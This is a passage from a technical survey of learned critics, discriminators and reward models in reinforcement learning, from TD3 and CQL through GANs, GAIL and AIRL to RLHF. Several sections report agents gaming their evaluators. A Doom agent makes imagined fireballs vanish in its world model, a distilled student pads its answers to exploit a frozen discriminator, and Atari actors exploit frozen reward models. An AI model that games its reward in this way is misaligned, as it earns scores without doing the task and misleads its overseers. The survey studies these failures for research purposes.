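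They trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, to see whether this happens in practice. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes in which the current actor started from states in the replay buffer.

They also trained critics on Hopper with target networks that updated at different speeds. When the actor stayed fixed, the critic's estimates converged at every speed, though they fluctuated more without slow targets. When the actor was learning from the critic, fast-updating targets made the estimates diverge. An inaccurate critic makes the actor worse, and a worse actor makes the critic overestimate more.

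### TD3's remedies

Fujimoto and colleagues made three changes to DDPG and called the new algorithm TD3, for "twin delayed" DDPG.

The most important change is to use two critics and take the lower of their estimates in each target. In the example with ten actions, suppose an agent chooses the action that one critic rates highest, and a second critic with independent errors also estimates its value. The lower of the two estimates averages about −0.05, compared with 1.5 for the first critic alone. Real pairs do less well because they learn from the same replay buffer and targets, so they share some errors. Taking the minimum can also make estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered that much less harmful than making them too high. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors don't spread in the same way.

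TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its error before the actor uses it. Finally, it adds a little noise to the action used to compute each target. A critic may wrongly rate one exact action far above its neighbours, and the noise averages this false peak with the values around it.

The table gives the highest average return over ten runs of a million steps each. "Re-tuned DDPG" has TD3's network design and settings but none of the three changes.

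| Task | DDPG | Re-tuned DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

Better tuning accounted for most of the gain on HalfCheetah but none of it on Ant, a four-legged walker. Fujimoto and colleagues also removed one change at a time and measured the average return at the end of training. Without the lower-of-two rule, the return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah. Overestimation was therefore a serious obstacle on some tasks and almost irrelevant on HalfCheetah. Removing the delay or the noise had less effect on most tasks, though removing either one reduced the return on Hopper by more than a quarter.

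*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) addresses the underestimates that TD3 can produce by taking the lower of two critics' estimates. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on TD3. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) addresses the slow progress of actors that follow only the critic's gradient. In all of this work, the actor still depends on the critic's estimates.

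### Critics that get no new experience

In the DDPG loop, the actor tries actions the critic overrates, and the low returns that follow correct the critic. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as logs from a robot or a hospital, because new trials would be expensive or dangerous. The critic still has to rate every action the actor proposes, including actions missing from the recordings, for which there are no returns to correct its errors.

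The lower-of-two rule is far too weak for this setting. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap between predicted and true values on recorded data from Hopper, a task where TD3's total return had been about 3,564. With the minimum of two critics, the predictions were 3.7 million too high on one dataset and 26 trillion too high on another. With the minimum of 20 critics, they were still too high by about 24,000 and 885,000 respectively.

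Their own method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, makes the critic deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual squared error:

α × (average Q for the actor's actions − average Q for the recorded actions)

The weight α sets the strength of the pessimism. Training lowers the estimates for actions the actor favours and raises those for actions in the data. The two effects cancel where the actor and the data agree.

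In the simplest case, one update changes the critic's estimate for an action by −α(p/q − 1), where p is the actor's probability of choosing the action and q is the action's share of the data. If the actor picks an action 90 per cent of the time and the data contains it 10 per cent of the time, its estimate falls by 8α. The estimate for the only other action, with the percentages reversed, rises by about 0.9α. The critic may therefore overrate some individual actions, but its average estimate, weighted by how often the actor picks each action, falls by about 7.1α. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, this average is a lower bound on the actor's true value. The proof covers critics that store a separate value for every case and critics that use some simple kinds of function, but not deep networks in general.

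The bound also held for deep networks in the CQL experiments. On the two Hopper datasets, CQL's predictions were 43 and 7 points too low. The predictions of a rival method that keeps the actor close to the recorded behaviour were 66 and 4 points too high, which was also far more accurate than the paired critics.

The scores depended heavily on the data. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, CQL scored 91 on Walker2d after training on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, and no other method exceeded 3. When all the recordings came from a single controller, CQL was usually close to the best earlier method. For example, it scored 105 on expert recordings from HalfCheetah, against 107 for an actor that simply copied the recorded actions.

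Pessimism is a drawback when good behaviour is rare in the data. For an actor that always chooses one expert action, the formula lowers the estimate by α if half of the recorded actions are the expert's, and by 19α if only one in twenty is. This fits *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reports that CQL's performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d fell as the share of random data grew.

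### An agent that exploited its simulated game

An actor can also practise in a learned world model instead of the real environment, but it can then exploit the model's errors too. The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which predates the 2026 survey of the same name.

Their agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of more than 750 counted as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The actor had only 1,088 weights and trained entirely inside the imitation by an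 evolutionary method, which tries many sets of weights and builds on the best. There was no critic, so the predicted survival time served as the evaluation.

In early experiments the actor found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they began to form, neither of which works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the actor sought out situations that were unlike the recorded games and that the predictor got wrong. They add that the actor's inputs included the predictor's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

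To address this, they made the imitation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained an actor at each of five temperatures and tested each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
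| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two actors with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than chance. The actor that did best in the real game had the second-lowest simulated score. At 1.30, the simulation was so chaotic that the actor learned less, although its real scores were much more consistent.

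The results at low temperature are only partly due to the actor exploiting flaws in the simulation. At 0.10 the simulated monsters failed to shoot no matter what the actor did, so almost any behaviour would have earned a high score. The early experiments are clearer evidence of exploitation, because there the actor's own movements put the fireballs out. The simulated scores in the table also don't show that 1.15 is the best setting, and finding it took tests in the real game.

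The case was still a standard warning in 2026. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it and concludes more generally that an agent trained in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

### Dreamer's imagined practice

The Dreamer agents put a critic inside the world model. A world model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead, so an agent can only imagine a short stretch at a time. An actor that considers only the rewards within that stretch becomes short-sighted, so the critic estimates the rewards that will come after it. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines also has a trainable critic rate a world model's predicted states.

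In *Dream to Control*, the first Dreamer agent learned 20 simulated control tasks from images and reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment. PlaNet, an earlier agent that planned with a world model but had no actor or critic, scored 332. D4PG, a descendant of DDPG without a world model, scored 786 after 100 million steps. Practice in imagination had therefore replaced most of the real experience that D4PG used. Dreamer was also less sensitive than PlaNet to the number of steps it imagined, largely because of its critic.

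*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. In training, the actor starts from a remembered situation and chooses an action, the world model predicts the resulting latent state and reward, and the two repeat this for a total of 16 steps. The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state, using the predicted rewards and its own estimates for later states.

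The actor relies heavily on those estimates. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so if the reward were the same at every step, about 95 per cent of the return would lie beyond the sixteenth step, and the critic supplies all of that part.

DreamerV3 trains its actor on the advantages of imagined actions, rather than on the critic's gradient as the first Dreamer did. Several measures limit the critic's errors. Its output starts at zero, because with random starting weights it could predict large rewards that don't exist, which would delay learning. A penalty keeps its predictions close to those of a slowly changing average of its past versions. The critic also trains on sequences of real rewards from memory as well as on imagined ones. The agent continues to act in the real environment, so if it learns a trick that works only in the model, it soon collects data that can correct the model.

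Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier agent, VPT, needed human recordings and 720 graphics processors for the same length of time.

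Dreamer 4 trained its actor without the real environment, so the actor had the same opportunity to exploit the world model as the one in Doom. Hafner and colleagues limited this in several ways. They used a KL penalty to keep the actor close to a frozen copy of itself, made after it had learned to imitate human players. They also started each imagined sequence from a recorded situation, which kept it close to what the model had seen. Half of the recorded sequences in this stage showed a player completing a task, and training the world model on those would have made it predict success too often. They therefore trained its predictions of the game only on the other half, a uniform sample of play.

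A person tested the model itself by playing inside it, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

The actor was tested in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, while an imitation-only agent built from Google's Gemma 3 model made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Imagined practice also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation stage, so at least some of what the actor learned in the model applied to the real game. The actor obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of episodes. All the DreamerV3 agents had found diamonds, but they learned from 100 million steps of real play and had an easier rule for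 breaking blocks.

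## Evaluators trained against the actor, from 2014

Even when nobody can write down a reward for a critic to learn from, there may be plenty of examples of good behaviour, such as recordings of a person stacking blocks. A discriminator can turn these examples into a reward, which is higher when the discriminator misclassifies the actor's behaviour as an example. The actor and the discriminator both keep learning, so if the actor finds behaviour that the discriminator wrongly scores highly, the discriminator's next updates can lower that score.

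### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this design for generating images. The actor in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a network G called the generator, which turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks act on the same quantity:

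min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over noise. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator gives a high probability.

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator for k steps on a mixture of real and generated images and adjusting the generator once. The generator's gradient passes back through the discriminator, in the same way that DDPG's actor follows its critic's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would take too long, and the discriminator would overfit on a limited set of images.

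For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. An output with probability p_real in the data and p_generated under the generator contributes p_real · log D + p_generated · log(1 − D) to the total, which is largest when:

D = p_real / (p_real + p_generated)

The formula applies to any kind of behaviour. Suppose experts turn left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and the actor does so 20 per cent of the time. The best discriminator scores a left turn 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and a right turn 0.2, so the actor learns to turn left more often. If it overshoots and turns left 95 per cent of the time, a left turn scores about 0.46 and a right turn 0.8, so it learns to turn left less often. When the actor matches the experts, both turns score 0.5, so a new actor trained on that final discriminator would learn nothing about which way to turn.

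Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches the minimum only when its distribution equals that of the data, and that training gets there if the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and training updates the generator's probabilities directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likewise ties convergence to updates made "directly in function space". Real training updates a network's weights instead, which the proof does not cover.

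At the start of training, the generator's images are so bad that the discriminator confidently rejects them. A discriminator usually computes a raw score and converts it to a probability, D, with a logistic function. If D is 0.01, a small rise in the raw score lowers log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times as much, so the generator receives almost no guidance. The same rise increases log D by 0.99 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D, which gives a much stronger signal early on and has the same end point. The two players then no longer share a single objective, which *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes as permissible but less common.

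### Imitating an expert's behaviour

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the actor to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A small mistake can take the actor into a state missing from the recordings, where it is likely to make a larger one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, addressed this by having a discriminator compare the states and actions that the actor and the expert go through. An actor that drifts off course earns low scores there and learns to avoid drifting. One round of the method, known as GAIL, has three steps:

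1. The actor runs in the environment, and the program records the resulting pairs of states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards telling these pairs from the expert's.
3. The actor takes a reinforcement-learning step, with a reward that is higher for pairs that look like the expert's. A limit on the KL divergence stops its behaviour from changing too much in one step.

The actor receives only a score, because no gradient can pass through an environment whose workings are unknown.

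Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Their experts were agents already trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for some of the tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
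| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while behavioral cloning barely worked. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations scored below the −43 that random actions scored. Adding a bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score only to −32.

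GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations the actor needs, but not the amount of practice. On Humanoid, the actor trained for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much experience as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

### Discriminators, critics and rewards

A discriminator guides an actor much as a critic does. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) made the comparison exact by describing an environment in which a GAN is a type of actor-critic system. At each step the environment randomly shows either an image made by the actor or a real one. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. A critic that learns to predict this reward from the image shown is a discriminator, and an actor that follows the critic's gradient is a generator. The actor must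 not see the real image, or it could copy it.

The analogy fails because this actor cannot affect its reward. In pole-balancing, a better push delays failure, but in a GAN chance determines the reward, which averages 0.5 whatever image the actor produces. The critic learns only which image features tend to occur with reward. Once the actor adds those features to its own images, they stop predicting reward, and the critic lowers its estimates for images that have them. The critic's corrections therefore remove the actor's recent gains in estimated reward, whereas in an ordinary actor-critic system they help the actor get more reward.

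*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed a closer relationship between these networks and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. One standard version assumes that the expert follows a course of action τ with probability p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where the cost c is the negative of the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this assumption, the expert usually takes low-cost courses but occasionally takes a worse one.

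An ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio between the expert's probability and the actor's, which changes whenever the actor does. But if the program can compute q(τ), the actor's probability of taking that course, it can insert this known value into the formula:

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

The discriminator then has to learn only p. At the junction, the actor first turns left with probability q = 0.2, and D = 0.8, which gives p = q · D / (1 − D) = 0.8. After training, q has risen to 0.8 and D has fallen to 0.5, but the estimate of the expert's behaviour is still p = 0.8. With Z = 1, this estimate implies a cost of 0.22 for turning left and 1.61 for turning right. Finn and colleagues proved that a GAN with this kind of discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning.

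### Recovering a reward that still works elsewhere

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine tried to put this into practice. Their direct implementation, which judged whole courses of action, learned poorly because its estimates were too noisy. Judging single steps worked much better, but the learned reward was tied to the environment in which the expert had acted.

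This happens because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert turns left at a junction because the goal lies that way. A reward for reaching the goal would explain the turn, and so would a reward for turning left. If the left-hand road later closes, only the first reward still leads an agent to the goal. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether the learned reward contains such a term.

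Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, gives the extra term a place of its own. Inside the discriminator, the learned function has the form:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

This looks like the temporal-difference error. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a further technical condition on how states connect is met. After training, the designers can discard h and use g to train a new actor in another environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the restriction to state-only rewards in its analysis of when AIRL's reward transfers.

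To test this, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new actor trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by an actor trained on the true reward. GAIL's discriminator leaves no usable reward to retrain on, so Fu and colleagues could only transfer its finished actor, which scored −58.8 and did not move forwards.

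AIRL transfers best when its reward depends only on states, but this restriction can worsen imitation when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,643.

### Instability and mode collapse

Two networks trained against each other may never settle. Suppose that experts turn left half the time and right half the time, but the actor always turns left. The best discriminator gives a left turn a score of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 and a right turn a score of 1. If the actor responds by always turning right, the scores swap, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the actor showing only half of the experts' behaviour at any moment.

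Producing a few kinds of output while ignoring the rest is called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of it under the name "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains too long without an update to the discriminator turns many different noise inputs into the same image. Pfau and Vinyals list some remedies:

- Training pauses for whichever network is getting too strong.
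- The discriminator's targets change from 0 and 1 to slightly less extreme values, so that its gradient does not vanish when it is confident.
- A penalty discourages both networks from moving far from the average of their past weights, which reduces oscillation.
- The discriminator judges a whole batch of images at once, so it can notice that they are all alike.

They also tried using a replay buffer, as in DDPG, to show the discriminator old images as well as new ones. In their experiments, this failed to give correct results even on simple distributions.

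Some loss of variety comes from the objective rather than from unstable training. Finn and colleagues consider a generator too simple to reproduce everything in the data. Ordinary training makes it spread its probability over all the examples and the gaps between them, whereas adversarial training makes it cover as many kinds of example as it can without filling the gaps. Suppose experts pass a tree on either side, and the model can represent only one direction with some spread. After ordinary training it will often hit the tree, whereas after adversarial training it will pick one side and drive safely, though it will imitate only some of the experts.

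### Discriminators that learn the wrong features

A discriminator can learn to distinguish the actor from human demonstrators without learning anything about the actor's task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to handle blocks, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. At first, the discriminator can recognize the actor by its clumsiness. As the actor becomes more skilled, the discriminator relies more on irrelevant differences, such as lighting or the initial position of an object. The actor can't change these, so the reward no longer helps it improve.

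Adding two irrelevant blocks to a lifting task was enough to cause this. The actor earned one point for every step on which the block was lifted, up to 200 per episode. A strengthened version of GAIL, which ended episodes early to keep successful behaviour rare in the actor's data, scored about 165 without the extra blocks and 30 with them. Its discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The actor did much better when training episodes started from the same positions as the demonstrations. When Żołna and colleagues tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as the actor's.

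The proposed remedy, TRAIL, uses images that contain no evidence of skill. By default these are the first ten frames of each episode, before either the person or the actor has done much. If the discriminator can distinguish the person's frames from the actor's, it must be using irrelevant features, so training pushes it to stop distinguishing them. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180. It also needed random changes to the images' brightness, colour and framing, without which the score fell to about 10.

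Simplifying the discriminator would not have solved the problem. To give useful rewards, it has to locate the target block, and a network that can do that can also locate the other blocks. TRAIL depends on the designers knowing that the opening frames are uninformative. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead trains the discriminator to rely more on features whose connection with expert behaviour stays the same under different conditions. It warns that an actor guided by irrelevant features can settle into states that "might not describe meaningful behaviours".

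### Discriminators for language models

Most reward models for language models are trained once on human judgements and then stay fixed. Reinforcement learning from generative adversarial feedback, a 2023 method, instead used a discriminator trained to tell the language model's answers from those of human experts. The discriminator's output served as the reward, so the language model learned from the experts' answers without direct access to them.

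*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the researchers could read its text but not its internal probabilities. The usual approach in that situation is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning for text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), also lets the student learn from its own answers.

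The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a single score for a prompt and an answer. For each prompt, training reduces:

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

Here σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores and 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher. The student then trains by reinforcement learning with D as its reward, because a gradient can't pass through the random choice of words.

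Chi and colleagues trained five students on 200,000 prompts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote its own answers to 500 test prompts and scored the students against them. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 with fine-tuning and 52.1 with GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, GAD improved this student's score each time, while fine-tuning left it unchanged or lowered it. The differences are small and depend on GPT-4o's judgments, but human judges also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

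Chi and colleagues isolated the effect of continued training by comparing a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. They trained the first on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and used it as a reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers up to 1,300 tokens long that looked little like the teacher's. With the discriminator that kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The updated discriminator could penalise length once it began to distinguish the student from the teacher. This is good evidence that co-training stops an actor from continuing to exploit a conspicuous error. The evidence is weaker for subtle errors, because the researchers looked mainly at length and GPT-4o's scores.

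GAD also had the old problem of a discriminator that wins too easily. It begins with a warm-up, one pass through the data in which the student learns to copy the teacher and the discriminator learns to compare them. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Without the student's warm-up, it fell to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could easily tell the two apart. *SODA* (2026), a later method for the same problem, also notes that GAD needs a warm-up. *TAD* (2026) again applies the approach to robots, learning a reward from recordings of a teacher's movements, and has no separate warm-up for its discriminator.

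### A critic that can declare a tie

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used adversarial training to teach reasoning. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answers, but a program can't do this for tasks such as writing poetry. The paper's method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. It uses one language model as both the actor, which reasons about a question and answers it, and the "critic" (a discriminator in this report's terms), which reasons about which of two answers came from the expert.

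In a simpler version, the critic saw one answer at a time and labelled it as the expert's or the actor's. As the actor improved, the critic's labels became close to random, and so did the actor's rewards. This is the same point at which D reaches 0.5, but here it is harmful because random rewards of 0 and 1 make training noisy. RARO therefore shows the critic both answers together and lets it declare a tie. The critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer and a fixed amount, such as 0.55, for a tie. At 0.55, the critic does better by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure which answer is the expert's. The actor also gets a fixed amount for a tie, so its reward is no longer random when the two answers are equally good.

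The table shows how often each method succeeded. The task in Countdown is to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. For poetry, the figure is how often OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's.

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
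| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

Training with the learned critic worked nearly as well as training with the checker on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It fell almost nine points short on DeepMath, where judging an answer can require solving the problem. Poetry has no independent check, so that result shows only that another language model chose RARO's poems more often.

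The critic also helped select answers after training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent.

Cai and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time for that model. Without a replay buffer of old answers for the critic, accuracy fell to 35.4 per cent, about the level of plain fine-tuning. A critic that sees only recent answers can stop detecting faults the actor no longer makes, which lets them return. A replay buffer had not helped Pfau and Vinyals with images, however. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the buffer. Removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6 per cent, but this difference is less certain because each figure has a margin of about 1.9 points.

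### Attacking a reward model in rounds

An evaluator can also learn from an opponent whose only purpose is to find its errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested a similar method in which people identify the errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues built a version called Adv-RM that needs no new human judgements.

An adversary was trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scored above average (R₁) and a second reward model scored very low (R₂). Its reward was R₁ − λR₂, with λ around 10. With λ at 10, an answer that the target scored 1 and the second model scored −2 would earn 21, while one that both scored 1 would earn −9. Disagreement of this size usually meant a bad answer. In a simulated setting with a known "gold" score, disagreement and quality correlated at −0.70 on the adversary's answers,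 compared with −0.05 on ordinary ones.

The adversary found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B favoured long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B favoured answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the highly rated answer was the worse one in 100 per cent of cases for Skywork's model, 83 per cent for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79 per cent for Nemotron 340B.

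Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded. An actor trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. The best quality it reached in the simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a delay in overoptimisation. The process took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

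Errors may have remained even though the final attacks failed. Adv-RM finds an error only where the two reward models disagree, so it misses any bad answer that both rate highly. Its examples were also fairly similar to one another, and adding many more than 1,000 of them made the trained actor worse.

### Oversight Leagues

*Oversight Leagues*, a 2022 proposal, would use this kind of competition to make an evaluator track human preferences. The agent would keep trying to earn undeserved high ratings, and the evaluator would keep learning to resist by training on those attempts.

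An important objection is that many evaluators fit the same examples. Suppose that every expert answer is correct, polite and written in British spelling. An evaluator that rewards any one of these qualities would rate the experts highly. Training the evaluator against the agent can rule out some of these options. If the agent writes polite but wrong answers, an evaluator that rewards politeness can no longer tell them from the experts', and training will push it towards something else. But if the agent never learns British spelling, an evaluator that rewards only spelling can always tell the two apart, as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator did by memorising where the blocks lay.

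Adding competing evaluators helps if they make different mistakes, since one may reject a bad answer that another accepts. It can't settle a question if neither the examples nor the agent's attempts provide evidence about it. In AIRL, for example, demonstrations could not distinguish a reward for reaching the goal from a reward for turning left. AIRL resolved this by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. An evaluator of human preferences would need a comparable assumption, or new human judgements on the cases where the remaining evaluators disagree.

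## Evaluators of human approval, from 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's judgements of which of two attempts at a task looked better, and used its output as the actor's reward. This method doesn't require demonstrations. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, so a discriminator would have no examples to learn from, but anyone who watches two attempts can say which looks more like a backflip. Developers of chat assistants later adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers have since measured how far an actor can raise a reward model's score before the actor's behaviour gets worse.

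### Turning comparisons into a reward

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a person watched two clips of the actor's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better or that they were equally good. The reward model gave a reward to every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

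This is the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the clips score 2.5 and 1, P is 0.82. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person picks the first clip and 1.70 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

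The formula depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding 10 to both totals does not change the probability. A comparison therefore shows which clip is better, but not whether either is good. People also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the probability in the example to 0.79.

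The actor practised with the current reward model while a program sent pairs of the actor's clips to the person and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, actors trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as actors that received the true reward. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons the actor never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

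### Freezing the reward model

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model learned only part of what makes good play from these early clips. The actor sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its volleys went on indefinitely.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied this failure in nine Atari games. The actors first imitated human demonstrations and then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons according to the game's real score, which the actor never saw. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new actor from scratch.

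The new actors did not do significantly better in any game than those that had trained while the reward model was still changing, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score fell sharply, because they had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

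New comparisons had prevented this in the original runs. Once an actor used a loophole often, clips of it appeared in the comparisons and lost, and the reward model's next updates lowered the reward for using it. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when some labels were wrong, but Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Discriminators that keep learning alongside the actor offer similar protection.

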